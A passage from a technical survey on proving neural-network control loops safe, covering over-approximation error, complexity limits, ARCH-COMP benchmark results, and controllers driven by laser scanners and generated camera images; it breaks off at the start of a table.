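A tool can also lose precision when it stores the set, even if it has handled the network perfectly. The square from the previous section became 1.41 times as wide each time the plant turned it by 45 degrees and the tool drew a new upright box around it. After ten such steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area. The true set is still the original square, because ten turns add up to 450 degrees, or one and a quarter full turns, and a quarter turn leaves a square unchanged.

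Specialists call this the wrapping effect. Linking several steps limits it but makes the calculation harder. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) presents an algorithm that decides, within a time budget, how many steps to link. It prioritizes the earliest steps, because small errors there compound over the rest of the horizon. On pendulum, cart and car benchmarks, it matched the precision of an earlier hand-tuned mixture in 20 to 70 per cent less time, but the trade-off between precision and computing time remains.

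Zonotopes only delay the wrapping effect. Their descriptions grow over a long horizon, so the tool has to simplify them, and each simplification reintroduces some over-approximation.

### Combinations of neuron states

Exact methods avoid these errors by determining whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. If a controller has 20 undecided neurons at each step of a 20-step horizon, there are 400 on-off decisions and up to $2^{400}$ combinations, a number with 121 digits. More generally, Sidrane and Tumova show that the worst-case cost grows like $2^{nm}$ for $m$ binary decisions per step and $n$ linked steps.

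Solvers rarely come near the worst case, because many combinations contradict each other (a car cannot be both far from and close to the car ahead) and a solver can discard a whole branch once its bounds settle the claim. The growth is still severe in practice. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) analysed VerticalCAS, the advisory system with nine small networks, and allowed the pilot three accelerations at every step. For an aircraft descending at 19.5 feet per second, they checked whether it was safe after a given number of one-second steps.

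| Steps | Separate programs, solved in parallel | One combined program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 2.9 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 10.7 s | 23 s |
| 4 | 40 s | no answer in two hours |
| 5 | 146 s | no answer in two hours |
| 6 | 797 s | no answer in two hours |

From one step to four, the combined program grew less than fivefold, from 3,190 constraints to 14,542, but its solving time rose from a fraction of a second to more than two hours. The parallel version solves a separate program for every sequence of pilot choices, or 729 programs at six steps. In the 2026 competition, CORA handled ten steps from the same starting states in about a tenth of a second, but the pilot followed a single rule, so the analysis didn't have to cover the 59,049 possible sequences of choices.

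### Splitting the initial set

Splitting the initial range helps against lost dependencies because each piece starts out narrow. In the toy loop with $u = -0.5x$, every piece still widens by a factor of 1.5 per step, but its centre moves towards zero as the true states do. Keeping all the computed ranges between −1 and 1 takes at least 58 pieces for ten steps and more than 3,300 for twenty.

The number of pieces multiplies across variables. A plant with two independent variables of this kind needs 58 × 58 = 3,364 pieces for ten steps, and a plant with four needs about 11 million. Tools therefore split only a few variables, and only coarsely.

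The competition's quadrotor shows how much computation this takes. It has 12 state variables, of which six vary at the start: three positions and three velocities, each between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach cut each position into eight parts and one velocity into two, and left the other two velocities whole, for 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces. The proof took 3,466 seconds, or about 3.4 seconds per piece with many pieces running in parallel. Cutting all six variables into eight parts would give 262,144 pieces and take about ten days at the same rate. If all 12 variables varied and the tool cut each into eight, there would be about 69 billion pieces.

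The computing time depends heavily on the tool. CORA proved the same claim in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full initial set, but it succeeded in ten seconds when Sasaki and colleagues reduced each variable's range to between −0.004 and 0.004. That box is a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, so filling the original set would take a trillion such boxes and, at ten seconds each, about 300,000 years. Larger boxes may well have worked, but a proof for a tiny box gives very little information about the full set.

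### Fast control

Control engineers usually prefer a controller that updates more often, but more frequent updates mean more steps to verify over the same period. In CartPole, one of the 12 competition benchmarks, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its command every 0.02 seconds. The network runs 500 times over the ten-second horizon, compared with 50 times in cruise control. If each step enlarged the computed set by one per cent relative to the true one, the computed set would be 1.6 times as large as the true set after 50 steps and 145 times as large after 500.

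The specification also requires great accuracy. The cart's position and the pole's angle may start anywhere within 0.1 of zero, but from the eighth second to the tenth, both of them and the pole's angular velocity must stay within 0.001 of zero. A tool therefore has to show that the set of reachable states shrinks to a hundredth of its initial width in position and angle, with hardly any overestimation left after 400 steps.

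CORA managed this only after each range in the initial set was cut to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the volume. The proof took 227 seconds. None of the other three tools reported a proof. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the methods more conservative.

More steps would do no harm if the error per step fell in proportion to the length of the step. Some errors do, but others arise at every step, however short. When the square turns through a total of 450 degrees, a tool that draws a new box every 45 degrees enlarges the box 32 times, while one that draws a new box every degree enlarges it about 2,250 times.

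ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured the effect on an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and steers by camera images. They divided its possible states (distance from the centre line and heading) into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft can reach from each one in one control period. They counted the cells from which it is guaranteed to stay on the runway.

| Updates per second | Cells proved safe |
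|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

Rounding to whole cells explains much of this. The cells are at least 15 centimetres wide, but at 100 updates per second and a heading of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways by less than one centimetre between updates. Some states near the edge of a cell still cross into the next one, and the analysis must then assume that the aircraft could be anywhere in that cell, including at its far edge. The modelled aircraft can therefore drift 15 metres sideways in one second, while the real one would move less than one metre.

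ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found a way to avoid the repeated rounding even for a controller that updates continuously, which would seem to be the worst case. In each cell they replaced the network with a linear formula plus an error margin, so that an ordinary tool for differential equations could follow the motion without stopping at every update. This marked 84 per cent of cells as safe, but it is not yet a full proof because it assumes that the network stays within the error margins. When they checked this assumption with leading network verifiers, the tools gave no result for about 80 per cent of the cells.

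### What theory rules out

Better software can reduce all this computation, but only up to a theoretical limit. Even for a ReLU network without a plant, deciding whether any input in one given set produces an output in another is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness proof, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired some of its details.

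The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let an input $x$ between 0 and 1 stand for a statement that is either true (1) or false (0). Two ReLU neurons compute

$$\max(0, x - \tfrac12) + \max(0, \tfrac12 - x)$$

which equals ½ only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring this output to be ½ forces a clear yes or no. Another neuron can check a condition such as "A or B or C" by computing $1 - \max(0, 1 - a - b - c)$, which is 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. With enough neurons of both kinds, finding an input that produces the required outputs means solving the puzzle, and such puzzles are the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

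Akintunde and colleagues proved that checking safety over a fixed number of control periods is coNP-complete when the plant is piecewise linear. In a coNP problem, a proposed counterexample, here a starting state together with the pilot's choices, can be checked quickly. Checking a single period is already coNP-hard, so a longer fixed horizon does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. Each added period does make the instance larger, however, and the VerticalCAS times reflect exponential growth with instance size.

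Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that, with no time limit, no algorithm can decide for every neural-network control loop whether it ever reaches a given set of states. This is true even if the plant simply returns the network's output as the next state, the network has only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and there is a single starting state.

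The proof builds a network that runs a program for a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that stores only two nonnegative whole numbers, called counters. The machine has four instructions: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter unless it is zero, jump to another line if a counter is zero, and stop. Such a machine can still carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. The current line $p$ and the counters $c_0$ and $c_1$ describe the machine completely at any moment. The network takes these three numbers as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction.

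A few ReLU neurons suffice for each line of the program. They first need a signal $a$ that is 1 if the machine is at line $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, one formula that does this is

$$a = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \max(0, p - \ell) - \max(0, \ell - p)\bigr)$$

An instruction to add one to a counter $c$ becomes $c + a$, and an instruction to subtract one becomes $\max(0, c - a)$. In both cases the line number rises by $a$. For a jump to line $\ell'$, the neurons compute $z = \max(0, a - c)$, which is 1 only if the machine is at this line and the counter is zero. The new line number is then

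$$p' = p + a + (\ell' - \ell - 1)\,z$$

which gives $\ell'$ if the jump happens, $\ell + 1$ if the counter is above zero, and $p$ if the machine is at some other line. The groups of neurons for all the lines work side by side. Only the group for the current line changes anything, and the others copy their inputs. The last layer adds up the results and subtracts the surplus copies.

The loop starts at $(0, 0, 0)$, and the unsafe states are those in which $p$ is the number of the stop instruction. The loop is safe exactly when the program runs forever. For example, a program could test the odd numbers in order and stop at the first that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the corresponding loop is safe.

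The theorem limits practical verification less than it may seem to, because it rules out only a single algorithm that works for every loop over unlimited time. Over any fixed number of steps, the loop in the proof is trivial to check, because it has one starting state and one run. Proofs are also still possible for particular loops, such as those in which the reachable set stops growing or a control envelope covers the network's commands.

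The construction also depends on counters that can grow without limit. An earlier proof by Akintunde and colleagues instead stores a computer's memory in the digits of two real numbers, which requires unlimited precision. Numbers on real hardware have limited range and precision, but a controller can still distinguish far too many states to enumerate.

In theory, finding a failure is easier than proving safety. Schilling and Zimmermann show that deciding whether a violation exists is semi-decidable for a class of plants that includes some models of adaptive cruise control. An algorithm can check one step, then two, then three, and it will eventually find a violation if one exists, but it may run forever if the loop is safe.

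### Why the number of neurons says little

Network size is an unreliable measure of how hard verification will be, though reports often use it as one. In the competition results, CROWN-Reach took about a thousand times as long on one benchmark as on another, even though their networks have the same design, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach |
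|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 500 | 8 s | 11 s |
| Attitude control | 192 | 5 s | 3 s |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 33 s | 3,466 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 128 | 412 s | 135 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 128 | 2 s | 22 s |

The gap between attitude control and the quadrotor comes from the number of state variables, their starting ranges, and the horizon. Attitude control has six state variables, each starting within a range of 0.01, and a horizon of 30 steps. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which start within a range of 0.8, and a horizon of 50 steps.

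The two navigation networks give the cleanest comparison because they have the same size, plant, specification and initial set, and differ only in training. The standard network learned from single points and the robust one from sets of states, which tends to make the robust network's commands vary less from one state to the next. CORA proved the robust network safe about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could prove only the robust network safe.

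The approximation error depends on the network's weights as well as on how many neurons are undecided, meaning that their inputs could be positive or negative. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input lies between $-r$ and $r$. The two parallel lines that enclose its output most tightly are $r/2$ apart. If the network multiplies this output by a weight of 100, the error in the command is $50r$. If a larger network adds the outputs of 1,000 such neurons, each with a weight of 0.001, the total error is at most $r/2$. The larger network has a thousand times as many undecided neurons but a hundredth of the error. A network whose output changes steeply with its input also widens the set of possible states more at each step, which leaves more neurons undecided at the next.

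Sometimes the main difficulty seems to be the specification rather than the network or the plant. No tool has solved spacecraft docking, although its plant is linear and its network has 512 neurons and runs only 40 times. The specification limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues say the problem is hard because this limit is nonlinear.

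A proof can also fail because the initial set comes close to the speed limit. The spacecraft may start 99 metres from its target at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. A tool that overestimates the speed by two per cent at that point cannot prove the claim, however good its analysis of the network. JuliaReach found its proof after halving the range of starting velocities, which reduced the highest starting speed to less than half the limit.

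## How large are the systems that can be proved safe today?

In the 2026 competition, no tool proved a claim about a plant with more than 12 state variables. No proof for a full initial set covered more than 50 control periods, and the largest single network of known size in such a proof had 500 neurons. The tools may be capable of more, because the competition has a fixed list of mostly small problems. Two methods from 2026 give some idea of how much more. CLIPPER was run on many of the same problems, and DiffReach was run on a plant with 72 state variables.

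### The competition from 2019 to 2026

The first edition, in 2019, had three tools and five problems. The problem list later grew to 12 and has not changed since 2024. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools for 2025. NNV did not take part in 2026, which left CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. All four ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and about a terabyte of memory, so their times are roughly comparable.

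Sasaki and colleagues call the networks fairly simple. None has more than about a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The controller with the most inputs (12) and outputs (6) is for a simplified airplane, and it fails its specification.

The table lists the results for each problem, fastest proof first. An asterisk marks immrax because it analyses a network that acts continuously. Akinwande and colleagues give the network sizes for the airplane, the single pendulum and the larger controller of the cart on a spring. Neither paper gives a size for the double pendulum or CartPole.

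| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Proofs for the full initial set | Other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | immrax* 0.1 s, JuliaReach 0.5 s, CROWN-Reach 3 s, CORA 3 s | |
| Cart on a spring, stay within bounds | 4 | 300 | CROWN-Reach 3 s, CORA 9 s, JuliaReach 66 s | |
| Cart on a spring, reach a goal (two controllers) | 4 | 60 each | immrax* and JuliaReach under 0.2 s, CORA 2 and 5 s, CROWN-Reach 6 and 7 s | |
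| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | JuliaReach 7 s, CORA 8 s, CROWN-Reach 11 s | |
| VerticalCAS (eight cases) | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks of 100 | three cases, each in under 0.4 s | five cases falsified |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | CROWN-Reach 0.6 s, CORA 4 s, JuliaReach 4 s | immrax*: falsified |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not stated | CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 825 s | CORA: unknown |
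| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 4 | not stated | none | falsified |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | none | falsified |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | CROWN-Reach 3 s, CORA 5 s, JuliaReach 7 s | immrax*: unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s | JuliaReach: unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | none | CORA, JuliaReach: unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s | JuliaReach: no proof |
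| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | CORA 2 s, JuliaReach 8 s, CROWN-Reach 22 s, immrax* 33 s | |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | none | CROWN-Reach: unknown |

The competition has 23 claims if each controller and each VerticalCAS case is counted separately. For the full initial sets, the tools proved 14, refuted seven and left two open, docking and CartPole. CROWN-Reach proved all 14, CORA 13 and JuliaReach 11. immrax has results for only six claims. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues' table of immrax's results marks the claim as falsified, but their text says that immrax proved it. The other three tools proved the sample-and-hold version, so this contradiction concerns only the continuous one.

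These times do not include human work. CORA's developers tuned its settings for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's settings differ from one benchmark to the next. Neither tool supports a system that switches between networks, as VerticalCAS does, so both teams wrote a separate algorithm for it. JuliaReach also needed 240 boxes for the larger spring-cart controller and 21 for the unicycle. An engineer with a new controller of similar size is therefore unlikely to get a proof in eight seconds on the first attempt.

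The verdicts hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, and the two open claims remained unresolved. The most notable change was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the larger spring-cart controller from 232 to 66 seconds and on the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes, after its developers rewrote the libraries that handle Taylor models.

### Docking and the smaller initial sets

Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and a linear plant, but its specification is unlike any other in the competition. The other specifications compare state variables with fixed numbers or, in cruise control, with a linear expression. Docking requires

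$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054\,\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the distances from the target in metres and the dots mark velocities. The permitted velocities form a disc whose radius shrinks as the spacecraft approaches. A tool has to compare the speeds in its computed set with the limits at the matching positions. If it has lost track of which speed goes with which position, it must compare the highest speed with the lowest limit.

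The tightest starting state is only 0.007 metres per second below the limit. A spacecraft moving inwards from there without thrust would break the limit after about 11 seconds, so the network has to brake, and the tool has to prove that it brakes enough. CORA's computed set grew too fast over the 40 seconds to be useful for this check. CROWN-Reach and immrax reported no result.

JuliaReach needed halved velocity ranges for its proof, and these cap the starting speed at 0.198 metres per second. The speed limit never falls below 0.2, so every starting speed in the smaller set would be allowed at any distance. Halving the ranges removes most of the specification's difficulty.

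Three proofs in the competition cover only a reduced initial set. The share of the original volume that remains is the product of the reductions in each variable:

| Benchmark and tool | Reduction | Share of the original volume |
|---|---|---|
| Docking, JuliaReach | two ranges to 50% | $0.5^2$, or 25% |
| CartPole, CORA | four ranges to 40% | $0.4^4$, or 2.6% |
| Quadrotor, JuliaReach | six ranges to 1% | $0.01^6$, or one trillionth |

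CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the claim for the full set on the quadrotor, so JuliaReach's weaker result comes from the tool's imprecision, not from the controller.

Even a full initial set can be small compared with the range of conditions a machine would meet in use. The unicycle starts in a square of 5 by 5 centimetres, about ten metres from its goal, and its initial heading varies by only about half a degree and its speed by a centimetre per second. Covering a square of 10 by 10 metres, with every heading and every speed up to 1.5 metres per second, would take about 3.8 billion such sets. If CORA could verify each one in eight seconds, as it did the first, the whole job would take about 950 years on the competition's server. Larger sets would reduce the number, but the tool would lose more precision on each one.

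### CLIPPER's results in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 claims from nine of the competition's benchmarks, leaving out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and CartPole. They compared it with five other tools on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. All the tools analysed the plants in discrete time, with one forward Euler step per control period, whereas the competition used continuous time.

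Four of the 12 claims are false in this version. For these, Akinwande and colleagues count an instance as solved if the tool computes the reachable sets, and they use the results to compare speed and precision. Separating the true claims from the false ones gives a different picture of the lead:

| Tool | Solved, of 12 | True claims proved, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
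| immrax | 7 | 3 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

No tool solved the quadrotor or docking problems. CLIPPER proved one more claim than CORA, the one about attitude control, but CORA proves the continuous-time version of it in five seconds.

CROWN-Reach's results show how much the set-up matters. It proved every provable claim in the competition, taking three seconds on cruise control, but in discrete time it solved only four instances and failed on cruise control. It has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to replace the continuous integration with the Euler step. They also checked every tool's settings against those its developers had used in the competition. They had to run CORA less precisely on cruise control because its usual setting made it crash. Despite these checks, the comparison is still between a tool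 built for discrete time and some that their developers had tuned for something else.

CLIPPER was often very fast. It proved the cruise control system safe in half a second, while OvertPoly took 12 seconds and CORA took 60. On the unicycle it took 79 seconds, while OvertPoly took over an hour and OVERTVerify four and a half hours, so it greatly extends what this family of optimisation-based tools can handle. CORA was faster on systems where a vehicle turns. It took 13 seconds on the unicycle and 7 seconds on the robust navigation controller, where CLIPPER took 106.

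The discrete-time results don't carry over to the original plants. Three of the four false claims, both goal claims for the cart on a spring and the single pendulum, are true in the competition's continuous-time version with sample-and-hold. The cart shows why. Without its actuator, it obeys $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_1$, and it swings forever with the same amplitude. One Euler step of length $\delta$ multiplies the amplitude by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ seconds, ten steps multiply it by

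$$\left(\sqrt{1.25}\right)^{10} = 1.25^5 \approx 3.05$$

so the discretised cart swings three times as far after five seconds as it should. The actuator adds an acceleration of at most 0.1, which is too weak to correct this.

One of CLIPPER's six proofs does not fit the published set-up. For the larger spring-cart controller, Akinwande and colleagues state a time step of one second and require the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2. Starting from the centre of the initial set, Euler steps of that length take the position from 0.65 to 0, then to −1.33 and then to about −2.7. No network output can prevent the violation at the third step. CLIPPER and four other tools nevertheless certified the claim, so either they used a finer time step than the paper states or they checked a different claim. Until that is clear, it is better to count five proofs and treat the sixth as unresolved.

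### A swarm with 72 state variables

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, simulated a much larger plant: six quadrotors, with 12 state variables each, flying in six directions while spring-like forces pulled them towards the centre of the group. Their tool, DiffReach, over-approximated the reachable states for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds in about 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor. A single quadrotor took 0.14 seconds.

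DiffReach achieves this by restricting the Taylor models. A full quadratic polynomial contains a term for every pair of variables. With 72 state variables plus time, there are 2,701 such terms for each state variable, or about 194,000 for the whole plant. DiffReach writes the state as

$$c + Az + B\,\tau z + I$$

where $z$ contains the initial variations and time, $\tau$ is time, and $I$ is an interval for everything else. It drops all quadratic terms that do not involve time, so the matrices $A$ and $B$ have only 5,256 entries each. Because they have a fixed size, a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel.

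The swarm's computed sets were still fairly tight. In the position variables, they were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. The true sets may be somewhat wider than that spread, in which case the true ratio would be lower.

This is good evidence that the number of state variables is not a hard barrier. It is weaker evidence about proofs of safety, because Shen and Chou measured the size of the sets but did not report whether the swarm meets a specification, such as that the quadrotors never collide. Their results section also does not describe a controller network for the swarm. The starting positions and velocities vary by 0.05, compared with 0.4 in the competition, so each quadrotor's initial set has about 1/260,000 of the volume. The horizon is two seconds instead of five.

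The structure of the plant also helps. The quadrotors affect each other only through the springs, so the swarm is close to six separate 12-dimensional problems. A robot arm is different, because each joint moves everything beyond it. Shen and Chou tested a planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables over 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, and compared the computed range of the hand's position with 100,000 simulated runs:

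| Method | Sideways range | Vertical range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, whole initial set | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

The arm has fewer state variables and a shorter horizon than the swarm, but its computed vertical range was almost twice the simulated one. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the excess to 44 per cent vertically and 53 per cent sideways.

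Long horizons caused more trouble than large numbers of state variables. Shen and Chou also tested a single quadrotor under a neural controller, with horizons up to five times as long as in their standard test. In 42 per cent of the runs the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the ranges for roll, pitch and yaw into eight pieces reduced this to 24 per cent. At the longest horizon, the computed volume was 18.6 times the sampled volume without splitting and 6.2 times with it, counting only the runs that stayed finite.

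### How far behind open-loop verification?

VNN-COMP, the competition for verifying networks without a plant, uses far larger networks. Its benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The quadrotor's controller has about 9,300 weights, and the docking controller has about 68,000. Sasaki and colleagues also note that their networks are much simpler than some that tools can analyse in isolation.

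A closed-loop tool has to analyse the controller once per control period, which the comparison leaves out. Even so, 50 copies of the quadrotor's network contain 9,600 neurons, which is small by VNN-COMP standards. The tool also has to analyse 50 copies of the plant's equations, which include sines, cosines and products.

On all of these benchmarks, CLIPPER split the range of a state variable, never a neuron, which suggests that the plant was the main source of error. In a first pass over the unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons were unstable, so a proof about a network of that size can involve very few neurons that are hard to analyse.

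Akinwande and colleagues still list network size among the obstacles to practical use. The competition results can't confirm or refute this, because all the controllers are small and take a few state variables as input instead of images. Sasaki and colleagues want future editions to include larger networks, more complex plants and harder specifications.

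## What happens when the controller works from a camera or a laser scanner?

Many useful controllers read a camera image or a laser scan instead of a few state variables, and a proof then needs a model of the sensor as well as of the plant. With $P$ for the sensor, $C$ for the controller network and $D$ for the plant, one control period is

$$x_{k+1} = D\bigl(x_k,\; C(P(x_k, e_k))\bigr)$$

where $x_k$ is the state and $e_k$ stands for everything else that affects the reading, such as the weather. For a camera, nobody has a formula for $P$. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a rule that a network must recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. The rule is easy to understand, but it isn't a mathematical statement until someone defines the set of all such images.

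The network also has far more inputs. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072, and halving the range of each would give $2^{3072}$ pieces. Much of the research on image networks avoids both problems by letting every pixel of a given image vary by a small amount. This does not suit a moving vehicle because, as Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, and a range wide enough to cover that change would be too loose to prove anything.

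### A racing car with a laser scanner

A controller that uses a laser scanner in a corridor is easier to verify than one that uses a camera, because the geometry of the walls determines the scanner's readings. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried to verify the F1/10, a small car from an autonomous racing competition. In their model, the car drives through corridors with right-angled turns at up to about 2.4 metres per second, with constant throttle, and the network only steers. Ten times a second, the scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of its rays, up to five metres. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart.

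If the wall is at distance $d$ and a ray makes an angle $\gamma$ with the shortest line to the wall, the reading is $d/\cos\gamma$. This formula is hard to bound for rays that run almost parallel to the wall. If the wall is one metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a head-on ray by about 0.15 millimetres. For a ray at 75 degrees, the same turn can increase the reading from 3.86 to 4.13 metres.

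Corners are harder to verify because a ray there may hit any of four walls, each with its own formula. If the computed set of states does not determine which wall a ray hits, the tool has to follow every possibility separately. Ten undecided rays with two possible walls each give up to 1,024 cases, so Ivanov and colleagues describe the complexity as exponential in the number of rays.

The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons, using the reinforcement-learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. The car could start anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide and had to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough for one turn. They checked this with Verisig, the only tool in which they could express the scanner model. Verisig rewrites a network with smooth neurons as a hybrid system, so that a tool built to analyse the physical system can analyse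 the whole control loop. They split the starting range into strips 5 millimetres wide and, where the proof failed, into narrower ones, down to 1 millimetre.

| Rays | Neurons per layer | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | DDPG | 2 of 3 controllers proved |
| 21 | 128 | DDPG | 0 of 3 proved |
| 21 | 64 | TD3 | 3 of 3 proved |
| 21 | 128 | TD3 | 2 of 3 proved |
| 41 | 64 | TD3 | one controller, 98 of 100 strips proved |
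| 41 | 128 | TD3 | not finished |
| 61 | 64 and 128 | TD3 | not finished |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that Verisig can handle about 40 rays, less than four per cent of a full scan. This slightly overstates the result, because they stopped the last two strips of the starting range after 24 hours in the 41-ray case, leaving the claim for the whole range unproved. Each strip took 3.3 hours on average with 41 rays and between one and 2.4 hours with 21. The network accounted for only 5 to 12 per cent of that time, and the car and the scanner took the rest. In the cases that finished, each strip led to fewer than three paths on average, so using narrow strips limited the branching.

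Ivanov and colleagues then drove the 12 controllers with 21 rays through a real corridor of the same dimensions, ten runs each. The corridor had reflective surfaces, which the model left out. When a surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports that there is no obstacle in that direction. With most of these surfaces covered, the car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. With the surfaces uncovered, it did so in only 76. Sorting the runs by training algorithm and by Verisig's verdict shows where the difference arose:

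| Controllers | Runs in each setting | Safe, surfaces covered | Safe, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved (2) | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| DDPG, not proved (4) | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| TD3, proved (5) | 50 | 46 | 45 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 10 | 9 | 9 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, the proved controllers were safe in 91 per cent of runs and the others in 90 per cent, so having a proof did not predict safer driving. Ivanov and colleagues see a strong correlation between verification and safe driving in these runs, but the results support a weaker conclusion, that the scanner model was fairly accurate without reflections. With reflections, the training algorithm mattered far more than whether a controller had been proved safe. The two proved DDPG controllers hit a wall in 18 of 20 runs. These crashes do not contradict the proofs, which covered only a scanner that always reports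 the true distance.

How hard the controllers were to verify may have been more informative than whether they were verified. Verisig needed 2-millimetre strips for the two proved DDPG controllers and 5-millimetre strips for the five TD3 ones. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for narrower strips as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. But with so few controllers, the strip width cannot be separated from the training algorithm.

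Deleting five rays near the turn reproduced the failures in simulation. A DDPG controller that had crashed in all ten uncovered runs was safe in 24 per cent of simulated runs, and a TD3 controller that had crashed once was safe in 83 per cent. Neither algorithm produced a controller that could cope with the fault pattern, even though the pattern was known.

### A generated image in place of the camera

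*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the missing formula for a camera with a second neural network. It studies the taxiing aircraft from the discussion of fast control, a Cessna with a camera on its wing. The system reduces each camera image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network estimates the sideways position $p$ and the heading error $\theta$ from these pixels, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

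The generator of a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) stands in for the camera. A generator learns to produce images for a given state while another network learns to tell them from genuine ones. The inputs to this generator are the position, the heading and two numbers called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, then trained a smaller network to imitate it because verifiers could not handle the original design.

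The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing tools for small inputs can handle. Katz and colleagues divided the states into the 16,384 cells mentioned earlier. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every permitted value of the latent variables. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft could enter next. This produces a finite map of possible moves between cells, which a program can follow until it finds no new cells, so the result holds for any length of time.

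The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. An aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees also provably reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

These guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also leave out pixel noise, although earlier testing had found sequences of noise that make the aircraft leave the runway.

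A generator can also fail to reproduce images that were in its training data. One that Katz and colleagues trained produced only views between the dashes of the runway's centre line. A verifier could have proved a controller safe with that generator, but the proof would not have covered images that show the dashes. To detect such gaps, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can make to each training image, and measured the distance between the two. The generator they chose came much closer than the faulty one. Because the test uses only the training images, it cannot reveal conditions that are missing from them.

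### Joining several control periods

The cell method loses the link between state and command and rounds to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduced the first error by composition, analysing the plant's equations together with the networks. They reduced the second by unrolling, which joins two or three control periods into one long network so rounding happens less often.

The simplest form of composition adds the equations of motion to the network as one more layer. On the taxiing aircraft this failed, because the verifier's first, loose bounds on the steering angle reached 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. Cai and colleagues therefore used an exact analysis with star sets. They compared how many cells the aircraft might still occupy once the computed set had settled:

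| Method | Cells | Computing time for all cells |
|---|---|---|
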